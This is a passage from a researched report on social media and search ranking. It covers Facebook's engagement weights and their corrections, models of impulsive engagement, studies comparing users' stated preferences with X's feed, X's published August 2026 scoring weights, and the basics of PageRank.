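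The announced purpose of the change was to improve well-being, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. In another test, the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5%.

### Angry reactions and political posts

The first complaints came from people who wrote for the feed. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while news videos and articles on self-care and animals did poorly. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook traffic, so it had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's own analysis that November supported part of the complaint. Among links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites, those with more negative comments tended to get more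 clicks.

Political parties told Facebook researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents were the surest way to get engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and they have reasons to blame an algorithm for their tone, but researchers heard similar accounts from Taiwan and India.

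The best-documented correction is Facebook's cut to the weight of the angry emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that an angry reaction counted as much as five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020, before its weight was cut to zero that September. Users clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week, against 63 billion likes, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have earned only about 3% as many points as likes. But in 2019 Facebook's data scientists found them to be "much more frequent" on civic and health misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Managers had turned down earlier proposals to treat the emotions differently, partly because they were wary of judging one emotion worse than another.

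After Facebook set the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. Facebook adjusted other weights around the same time. It raised the weight of "love" and "sad" reactions from one and a half likes to two, and it stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes. Those changes may account for some of the improvement.

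Facebook was slower to change how it ranked reshares. Under a component called "downstream MSI", a post ranked higher if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In tests, weakening this component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it to other topics. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test that but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI had by then become a launch objective as well as a term in the ranking formula, so changes to the formula were themselves judged by their effect on MSI. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, employees face a similar pressure because companies often tie their performance targets to engagement.

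Facebook eventually went further for political posts. In *Political Content in Feeds*, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for these posts, and more on predicted negative feedback. People in the tests reported seeing less content they did not find valuable, and Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022. But according to an internal document, which Cunningham and colleagues also quote, the company had removed "all weight" on predicted comments and shares.

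In late 2021 Zuckerberg and the board also ordered a cruder measure, demoting posts on "sensitive" topics as far as possible. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, says that because established publishers cover sensitive topics heavily, they lost more views than outlets that users trusted less. It also reports that complaints about misinformation rose, charitable donations through the site fell, and about 60% of American users thought Facebook was bad for politics, the same share as before. The Washington Times (2023) quotes an internal verdict of "high and inefficient cost", and by summer 2022 Meta had chosen a gentler approach. The topic of a post was a poor proxy for its quality, whereas removing the reward for comments and shares had at least targeted the mechanism that staff had identified as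 the problem.

### When longer use means less value

Even a company that only wants to make its users happy has to infer what they want from what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this inference can fail. They compare the company to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because a guest keeps eating them, when the guest would rather the host took the bowl away.

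In their model, a user has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and knows what a visit is worth on average. The impulsive self reacts to each item, and if an item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one, whatever the reflective self would prefer.

The model has four quantities. Each item is worth v on average while the reflective self is still interested, and W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. The impulsive self takes over with probability p, which the paper calls the content's "moreishness". A visit then has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. The second lasts p/(1 − p) items, which the user no longer enjoys and which cost W each in lost time. Adding the phases gives:

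average length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero.

Take v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so that the first phase lasts ten items and is worth 5. The platform then selects content with a stronger and stronger impulsive pull:

| Impulsive pull (p) | Items per visit | Value to the user |
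|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| just under 0.833 | almost 15 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Someone watching only the middle column would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result that when the platform can vary only the impulsive pull, the setting with the longest visits leaves the user with no net value.

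Longer visits can also result from better content. If better content kept the reflective self interested for 14 items, with no impulsive pull, the visit would be worth 7 instead of 1. Both visits are the same length, so session data can't be used to distinguish them. Return visits are of limited help, because in this model the user comes back as long as a visit has any positive value.

Impulsive appeal is not always bad. Suppose that gripping content is also somewhat better, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The value of a visit then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, where visits last 11 items, and falls to zero when they last about 18.6 items. A platform in this position should increase engagement only up to the peak, but engagement data don't show where the peak is.

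The model counts only the reflective self's preferences as real, which is a philosophical choice, since people do enjoy things on impulse. It also assumes that users correctly forecast the value of a visit and that items don't get worse further down the feed. A platform can't use the model alone to show that an actual feed is past its peak, and needs other information, such as survey answers or long experiments.

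### What platforms found over months and years

Ranking by predicted engagement does bring people back. In the experiments that Cunningham and colleagues collected, users with roughly chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms and returned less often. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, reports that Adam Mosseri, Instagram's head, still says engagement can halve without algorithmic ranking. The dispute is over what happens when a platform adds other factors to the ranking formula.

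Workshop participants from several platforms had found that quality scores fall as predicted engagement rises, especially for political and health content and for posts that travel through long chains of reshares. In 2019 Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to score as low quality on its internal system. A 2020 analysis found that posts with very high reach, particularly the top 1 or 2%, were rated "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often. Between 60% and 80% of the 20 most-viewed posts and links in Facebook's public reports for 2021 and 2022 failed basic checks, for instance because the account was anonymous or the material was copied.

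Selection could explain part of this pattern, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. If a feed shows only posts that are either very engaging or very good, a dull post appears only if it is very good. Engagement and quality will then be negatively related among the posts shown, even if they are unrelated among all posts. The participants believed that the underlying relationship was real, but most of their data are private.

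Experiments that changed the ranking avoid that difficulty. Facebook kept a random group of users on a formula that left out some quality terms, chiefly those that demote clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month this group was more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. YouTube ran the opposite test, demoting "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of the holdout group. Goodrow's post mentions only a gain, of 0.5% over two and a half months. Because 0.5% is a loss in one account and a gain in the other, the size of either effect is uncertain, but in both accounts watch time was higher with the demotion by the end.

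In both cases, a company that launched or rejected changes after a test of one or two weeks would have made the wrong decision, even if it cared only about long-term use. People apparently need months to learn that a feed wastes their time, and few experiments run that long. The two-year result is also hard to check because it was made public in a journalist's book rather than a published study.

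Some kinds of engagement predict return visits better than others. Participants put more trust in actions that take effort or show intent, such as a long comment, a bookmark or a new follow. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern among infrequent Pinterest users, about 4% of whom became regular users. After controlling for how many items a person had seen, several shallow signals changed sign as predictors of that shift, while saving items and engaging deeply with varied content remained positive predictors. These are correlations, and people who save items may have been keener to begin with.

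Surveys are the other main correction. In 2019, Facebook began asking people whether a post was worth their time and ranking similar posts higher or lower based on their answers, according to its *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021). In a 15-day test in 2020, adding predicted survey answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items.

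The predictions are weak, though. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model accounts for about 4% of the variation. Answers also depend heavily on wording. People answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?", and most give four or five out of five to anything tolerable. Platforms can exploit the effect of wording by trying out questions until the answers support a demotion they already wanted. Former employees say that Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. A question chosen this way may work well in a ranking formula, but the answers are weak evidence that the public asked for the change.

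Companies can't decide every case by retention either. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham separates low-quality content, such as clickbait and scams, from "sensitive" content, such as nudity, hate speech and partisan attacks. Low-quality content attracts clicks but drives people away over time, so a company that cares about long-term use has a commercial reason to demote it. Sensitive content tends to attract clicks and bring people back, and platforms have been disappointed to find that users often say they like it. A company that demotes it anyway, on principle or to satisfy advertisers or regulators, should expect people to use its platform somewhat less.

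### Do audiences or algorithms favour low quality?

Defenders of the platforms can reply that the software only passes on what people choose. The best support for this comes from Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*. They collected nearly 11 million posts linking to news sites, mostly from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. Each site had a quality score that combined ratings from fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They compared posts by the same person, so differences between people in follower numbers or writing skill could not explain the result.

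On all seven platforms, a person's links to lower-quality sites drew more likes and reshares than the same person's links to higher-quality ones. The gap between the worst and best sites was about 7%. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so an engagement algorithm can't be the whole cause.

High-quality sites received far more engagement in total, because people link to them far more often, so the finding doesn't show that people prefer low-quality news. The gap the study found in favour of low-quality sites came largely from weak results for a few famous outlets, such as *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, rather than from unusual success for those sites. Paywalls did not explain it. The quality scores apply to whole sites, so they don't show whether the particular articles were accurate. The study left out Facebook and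 YouTube, where the data were not available in the same form.

Even if audiences do lean this way, a feed that ranks by predicted engagement adds to the effect by turning a 7% difference in response into a difference in position, which then produces more engagement. The difference in response may not carry over fully into position, though. On X, the only platform with data on views, low quality was only a fifth as strongly linked to views as to engagement. X may have limited the spread of low-quality posts, or the people who reshare them may have few followers.

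A stronger test keeps the audience the same and changes the ranking formula. Facebook did this when it cut the weight on angry reactions and when it added survey predictions to political ranking, and both times users saw less misinformation. The comparison by Mosleh and colleagues also holds the author fixed, so it can't measure how ranking changes what people write, and the Polish and Spanish parties said that it had changed what they wrote. Likes and reshares, including those on Mastodon, may come from the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, so they don't establish what people would choose on reflection.

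A simulation suggests that the effect of ranking by engagement also depends on how a site connects people. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) compared a chronological feed with one sorted by accumulated engagement, using the same kinds of artificial users on four networks. On a scale from −1 to 1, sorting by engagement raised the average quality of what users saw from 0.41 to 0.48 on a Facebook-like network and from 0.42 to 0.48 on a Twitter-like one. On a TikTok-like network, where any post can reach anyone, average quality fell from 0.38 to 0.03. A few early posts on that network got nearly all the attention, and their quality varied at random from run to run, much as in the Music Lab experiment.

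The simulated users reshared only posts above a personal quality threshold, which gives good posts an advantage they may not have with real audiences. The gains on the first two networks depend on that assumption. The result on the TikTok-like network is more troubling, because popularity ranking there no longer reflected quality even though users reshared posts based on quality.

### Borderline posts and Meta's change of course

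Both companies also reduce the reach of posts that come close to breaking their rules. Zuckerberg explained in 2018 that as content approaches the line of what Facebook allows, people engage with it more on average, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Changing where the line falls would not solve this, since some posts would always fall just inside it. Facebook instead showed posts to fewer people the closer they came to the line, to remove the incentive to post them.

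YouTube followed in January 2019 by recommending "borderline" videos, such as ones promoting false miracle cures, less often. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of its content. Goodrow reports that in the United States, the time people spent watching these videos through recommendations from outside their subscriptions fell by 70%. He disputes that borderline content is more engaging on average, and points out that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than other videos on the subject. But views depend on how often the site recommends a video, so a low count doesn't show how people respond once they see it.

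Facebook demoted suspect posts by halving their scores, which was enough for a typical post with a score of a few hundred. In 2019, according to Merrill and Oremus, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved. Facebook had weighted live video at up to 600 times the value of a like, which helped some low-quality videos spread very fast.

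In January 2025 Meta reversed much of this. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, announced that automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For milder violations, Meta would wait for a user to report the post. It would also end most demotions of posts that might break a rule, and require more confidence before removing anything. Kaplan estimated that one or two in ten removals had been mistakes. Meta would again rank political posts from accounts people follow using signals such as likes and views, which reversed part of the 2022 correction. In the United States, a notes programme would replace fact-checkers.

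Meta's integrity report for the first quarter of 2025 gave the first results. Enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the rise in violent and graphic content partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes, and the rise in bullying and harassment to a burst of sharing in March.

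Those figures fit the trade-off that any moderation threshold involves, but they make the new policy look better than it is, for two reasons. A company that removes half as many posts will make half as many mistaken removals even if its judgment doesn't improve. Meta also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, so posts that used to break those rules no longer count as violations, whatever their effect on the people who see them.

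### Plain-language controls

Meta's newest correction lets people state what they want. Instagram began testing "Your Algorithm" on its Reels videos in October 2025 and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). It shows users a list of topics inferred from their behaviour and lets them edit it. On October 13, 2026, Facebook added a version that lets users type what they want more or less of in ordinary language. After they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

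Such a request is better evidence than a click of what a person wants on reflection, but Meta limits what people can request. Instagram's version, for example, does not let them ask for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*).

Few people have used earlier controls. Most platforms at the 2023 workshop said that at most a few percent of users use any ranking control other than following accounts. One platform had increased participation as much as tenfold by making a control easier to find. Changing a default has a much larger effect than adding an option. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Workshop participants hoped that chatbots would make controls more flexible, but doubted that people who don't use buttons would type out what they want.

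A platform can learn from user feedback even when few people give it. Users gave Facebook posts about 200 positive reactions for every negative one. In 2022, engineers trained a model on negative signals, such as closing a post with the "X" in its corner, and ranked posts by its predictions. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. Because such a model uses a small group's complaints to rank everyone's feed, organised users have a reason to report or hide posts they don't want others to see. Some platforms now cap the influence of these signals or give each user a trust score.

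## X: published scoring weights and what users say they want

Facebook's scoring weights became public through a leak, but X has published its own. X's main feed, For You, mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from other accounts and ranks them by predicted engagement. Researchers have also asked X's users what they want to see and what they value in life, so the formula can be compared with their answers.

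### Four releases of the code

X, then called Twitter, first released ranking code in 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, found that key parameters and all the data were missing. An accompanying file listed some weights: a like counted half as much as a repost, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the post's author answered 75 times as much. The formula also gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, which the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed because it let people improve their feeds by marking what they disliked.

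On January 20, 2026, X published a rebuilt system, and Musk promised a new release every four weeks with notes on what had changed, as PPC Land (2026) reported. The new system dropped the old one's hand-made ranking features and relies on a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from Grok, a model made by Musk's company xAI. A release in May added code that lets outsiders run the ranking process from start to finish, according to the project's description, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026).

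X's most informative release came on August 13, 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that earlier releases had contained mostly a demonstration version of the model. The August release added the working weights, the code that trains and runs the model, and the systems that filter posts and score them for spam and abuse.

### From a few thousand posts to 35

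When someone opens For You, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, while two others, Phoenix and SimClusters, find promising posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted.

Phoenix then predicts how this user would respond to each remaining post. It makes about 60 predictions per post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through whose author used AI to trace the August code. The software combines them in a weighted sum.

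It then adjusts the total in several ways. Posts with a total below zero go into a narrow band just above zero, so they rank below every post with a positive total. If one author has several posts in the running, the n-th keeps only this fraction of its score:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

The first post therefore keeps 100%, the second 62.5%, the third about 44%, and no post keeps less than 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. This discount doesn't apply to original posts from followed accounts. Another step moves similar posts apart.

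X also gives posts by little-known authors a chance to be seen, much as Hacker News does with its pool of overlooked stories. In the August code, the software could move one post up towards 15th or 16th place if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people had seen the post.

Finally, the software selects 50 posts, runs safety checks that may remove some of them, and shows 35. It skips 26 of the checks when the user follows the post's author. Strict checks also remove harmless posts, and losing one matters more to a user who chose to follow its author. A post can therefore disappear from strangers' feeds while the author's followers still see it and reply to it. Many complaints about "shadow bans" probably come from authors in this position.

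### The August 2026 weights

Antipov and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* give the main values.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending the post by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening the post | 0.4 |
| Following a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
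| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take the action. The number of people who have already liked or reported the post does not appear in the sum. X's developers added a comment to the code on August 14 to correct people who, soon after the release, had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X puts the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of that of a like, so across all posts, predicted reports subtract less than half as much as predicted likes add.

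A hundred coordinated reports therefore mainly lower a post's score for people who behave like those who reported it. They don't subtract 23,400 points from the post. X counts a report for ranking only if the post had appeared in the reporter's home feed. The reports might still trigger moderation, which works outside this formula.

Two invented posts illustrate the effect of the weights. Post A is a political provocation and post B is a photograph of a garden. The example leaves out all other predictions.

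| | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.025 + 0.100 − 0.0432 = 0.0818 |
| Post B | 10% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.050 + 0.010 − 0.0432 = 0.0168 |

The viewer is twice as likely to like the garden post, but the provocative post scores nearly five times as high because the viewer is more likely to argue with it. Like Facebook's points for comments, the reply term is the same whether the reply is friendly or hostile.

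The negative weights can reverse this order. Post A would fall below post B if its chance of being marked "not interested" rose from 1 in 1,000 to slightly more than 1 in 400, or if its chance of being reported were just over 1 in 3,600. But this depends on annoyed readers using the menu to mark or report posts. If someone replies to every provocation and never marks one as unwanted, the model receives only evidence for showing that person more of them.

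### Friends' posts and bait for replies

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts meant to provoke anger). In the post, which is reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he explains that X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts a month earlier. The August code contains a smaller, fourfold increase. It adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts between people who follow each other, raising it from 5 to 20.

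Bier credits the change with cutting ragebait by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's reporter saw no such improvement in their own feed. In the example, the boost raises a friend's garden photo to 0.0468 and the discount lowers a stranger's provocation to 0.0614, so the provocation still ranks higher. The boost also applies to friends' provocations, so post A would score 0.3818 if a friend had written it.

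Once the weights are published, authors know what to aim for, a risk that the Knight First Amendment Institute raised in 2023. A week after the August release, Social Media Today listed the weights for marketers and concluded that the best way to maximise reach was to get people to reshare posts by copying the link. In July, *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) had already reported that X was using Grok to find accounts that openly solicit engagement and remove them from its revenue-sharing programme.

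X has kept changing the formula since August. A user who compares each release with the help of an AI model reports that by early December the weight on "not interested" had changed from −43.2 to −55.72 and the weight on a like from 0.5 to 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so the penalty had grown relative to a copied link, which still had a weight of 20, but had shrunk from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

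The same user describes new labels, introduced in November, for posts that appear to fish for replies, shares or clicks. A labelled post gets no credit for the action it fishes for. With the August weights, losing reply credit would lower post A's score to −0.0182, below post B's. But the final switch that would activate this rule is not in the public code, so outsiders can't tell whether the labels already affect the feed. The labels also target posts that ask for replies, so they may miss posts that provoke replies without asking.

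### Comparing the feed with what users want

The code alone can't show whether people want the posts that such a formula favours. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are what people do, and stated preferences, which are what they say they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two differ for political posts.

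In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, keeping them hidden during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

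Comparing the ranked tweets with the chronological ones separates the algorithm's effect from people's own choice of accounts. If someone follows angry people, both sets will contain anger, and only the difference between them comes from the ranking. The comparison doesn't show whether people prefer the angrier tweets, so the researchers also asked them.

The algorithm showed tweets that were more emotional, more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than those in the chronological timeline. Participants felt worse about that side after reading them. They did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. Readers reported more happiness, which the researchers had expected on the theory that platforms select for whatever brings people back, but they also reported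 more anger, sadness and anxiety.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the collected tweets that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's selection, but it may also have contained more posts that agreed with the reader's politics. This part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the third timeline. It was drawn from at most 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. The participants were crowd workers on desktop computers. They rated how each tweet made them feel, which doesn't show whether a month of such tweets would change their opinion of the other political side. Testing that requires changing people's feeds, as Gauthier and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues have done on X.

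### Nineteen values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, approached the question through people's general values. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users to match the population in ethnicity, gender and party. Each person answered a questionnaire on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A browser extension recorded the person's For You feed and the posts available from accounts they followed, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

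For each value, the researchers estimated how much more likely a post was to reach the For You feed if it expressed that value. They then ranked the values by this estimate and correlated that ranking with each person's own. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Compared with people's stated values | All | Democrats | Republicans |
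|---|---|---|---|
| Posts available from followed accounts | 0.30 | no difference by party | no difference by party |
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts people reposted | – | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts people liked | – | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts people replied to | – | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, but the algorithm tends to pick posts from those accounts that fit those values less well. It amplified posts expressing rule conformity, societal security and tradition, and demoted posts expressing caring and dependability. A replication found a similar result for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). The result for Democrats is therefore fairly secure, while the algorithm seems close to neutral for Republicans.

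Replies may explain this. People like and repost what fits their values, but they also reply to many posts that don't. X's 2023 weights, as Epstein and colleagues read them, counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. CSMaP's figures imply 54 times, but Twitter changed the file soon after releasing it. Someone who argues with a post would then see more posts like it and argue with those too.

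The evidence for this loop is thin. It comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people over 24 hours. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 of those actions. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism has to be tested in an experiment. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university article about the study, goes well beyond this evidence when it describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because most of the engagement was likes and reposts, which went to posts that matched people's values.

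What people value can also differ from what they want to read about. Someone who cares deeply about nature may find posts about it dull, and someone who ranks tradition last may want to know what traditionalists are planning. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about particular tweets. The study of values also covers only posts from followed accounts, so it leaves out the posts from strangers that X mixes in. Its data predate both the new model and the lower relative weight on replies, which was ten times the weight on likes in August 2026.

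### What young adults choose for an ideal feed

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied the same gap among Americans aged 18 to 24, using Facebook posts. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but had not engaged with those sources more than with others.

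Twenty of them then did an hour-long interview. Each chose one of three invented people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative), named the values that should guide this person's feed, and arranged posts from a set of 15. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement. The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = −0.669, p = 0.01). They had more trustworthy sources at the top and mixed left and right to about the same degree as the engagement feed.

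The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded four people for not having one. The threshold for having a gap was also low, since a participant only had to engage with a low-quality post and give that type of content one coin or less. Participants had ten coins for eight posts, so an even split would give each post 1.25 coins, and giving one coin is weak evidence of wanting to avoid something. The comparison feed ranked posts by total popularity and didn't predict what each individual would do, so it was more like Reddit's r/popular than X's For You feed.

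### Whether stated preferences flatter and narrow

Economists have usually trusted what people do more than what they say. People can tell a researcher they want balanced reporting without having to read it, and they may give the answer they think is expected. This objection applies especially to the interviews with young adults. Kim and colleagues used invented readers so that participants would not feel judged on their own habits, but someone who has just listed the values an ideal feed should serve is still unlikely to choose conspiracy theories for it.

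Still, in the study of 19 values, people's questionnaire answers matched the accounts they followed and the posts they liked and reposted. There would be little reason for this if people had answered only to make themselves look good. Wanting to look good may explain part of the match, though, since it was closest for reposts, which appear under the person's own name.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes a more direct test, comparing an algorithm that recommended what people actually wanted with one that recommended what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first algorithm's recommendations and enjoyed them more. After seeing the second algorithm's, they felt their time had been better spent, were more willing to pay for the service and said they were more inclined to use it again. There is stronger evidence from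 platform staff, who agreed at the 2023 workshop that adding survey answers about individual posts to the ranking can improve retention, which measures whether people actually return. This suggests that what people say they want is not mere pretence.

The worry about narrowing has more support. Milli and colleagues found signs of it in the timeline built from stated preferences, and Epstein warned in the Stanford article that reranking feeds by people's values could echo their tastes. Milli and colleagues' finding comes from people's own timelines, so it deserves more weight than the contrary evidence from Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues take the political mix in their participants' feeds as a sign that narrowing need not happen, but they had built that mix into the 15 posts, the participants were choosing for someone else, and 30% of the participants were political independents.

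How much a feed narrows the range of views users see probably depends on what the platform asks them. When asked "Do you want to see posts like this?", users may reject their opponents' posts along with insulting ones. Asking whether a post is accurate or informative at least lets them approve of one they disagree with, although partisans may still reject their opponents' posts.

Another approach is to let people set the values themselves. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave X users a slider for each of the 19 values and reordered their feeds to match. On average, the new order was almost unrelated to X's, scoring 0.06 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, although individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67. People recognised the effect of their settings 72.6% of the time with one value active, but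 only 61.5% with several, so someone who sets many sliders may not notice what is missing from their feed.

X's formula already includes some stated preferences, but they are all negative. Users can tell the company what they don't want by marking a post "not interested" or muting its author, and those signals carry some of the largest weights. The published weights include no comparable signal for readers who think a post was worth their time but don't want to like it, reply to it or share it.

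### What published code lets outsiders check

Outsiders can use the published code to look for rules that favour particular people or parties, and to check claimed figures such as the 468 likes or Bier's 15-fold boost.

Outsiders can't recompute the score of a real post, because they don't have the probabilities. X has published Phoenix's design, its training code and synthetic data for experiments, but not the trained numbers inside the live model or the behaviour data it learned from. X also hasn't published Grok's instructions for labelling posts, the advertising auction or several of the cutoffs for safety rules. Some settings differ between experimental groups, so two users may have different formulas.

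The missing predictions matter most for the question of political slant. In *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, a researcher comments that Musk would not need to write a political preference into the code. If populist posts attract more reactions, a model trained on reactions will learn to promote them. The researcher treats this as established for X, which the code can't confirm, but the mechanism is plausible. None of the published weights refers to tradition or caring, yet Epstein and colleagues found that an earlier version of the feed amplified one and demoted the other. They detected this by collecting real feeds from volunteers, and outsiders would have to do the same to learn whether the current model behaves differently.

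A public file also doesn't prove that X runs the same code on its servers. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Unnamed researchers saw the ranking code before the August release, as Pensler notes in *Auf GitHub*, but reading the code doesn't show whether X's servers run it.

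In August, X began testing a tool called Under the Hood with a random group of users whose accounts were at least a year old. It lets them download a summary of the labels that may have limited their visibility in the past month. Users can learn from it that X treated some of their posts as spam, but not how many readers they lost as a result.

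## Google Search: relevance, authority and human raters

Google's main objective in ranking search results is relevance to the query, because users type in what they want, whereas X has to infer it from their past behaviour. People other than the searcher can also judge that relevance.

An old way to estimate relevance is to count how often the query's words appear on a page, giving rare words more weight. A page that repeats "best running shoes" forty times scores well even if it is useless, and a good page on high blood pressure scores badly if the searcher typed "hypertension". Word counts also don't help rank thousands of pages that all contain the right words. Google originally addressed these problems by looking at links.

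### PageRank

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described PageRank in 1998. It treats a link as a vote for the page it leads to. Votes from high-scoring pages count for more, and a page with several links divides its vote equally among them. In the version where all scores add up to 1, the formula is:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ PR(q)/L(q), summed over every page q that links to p

Here N is the number of pages, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and d is usually 0.85. The score is the share of time a reader would spend on a page if they followed a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page.

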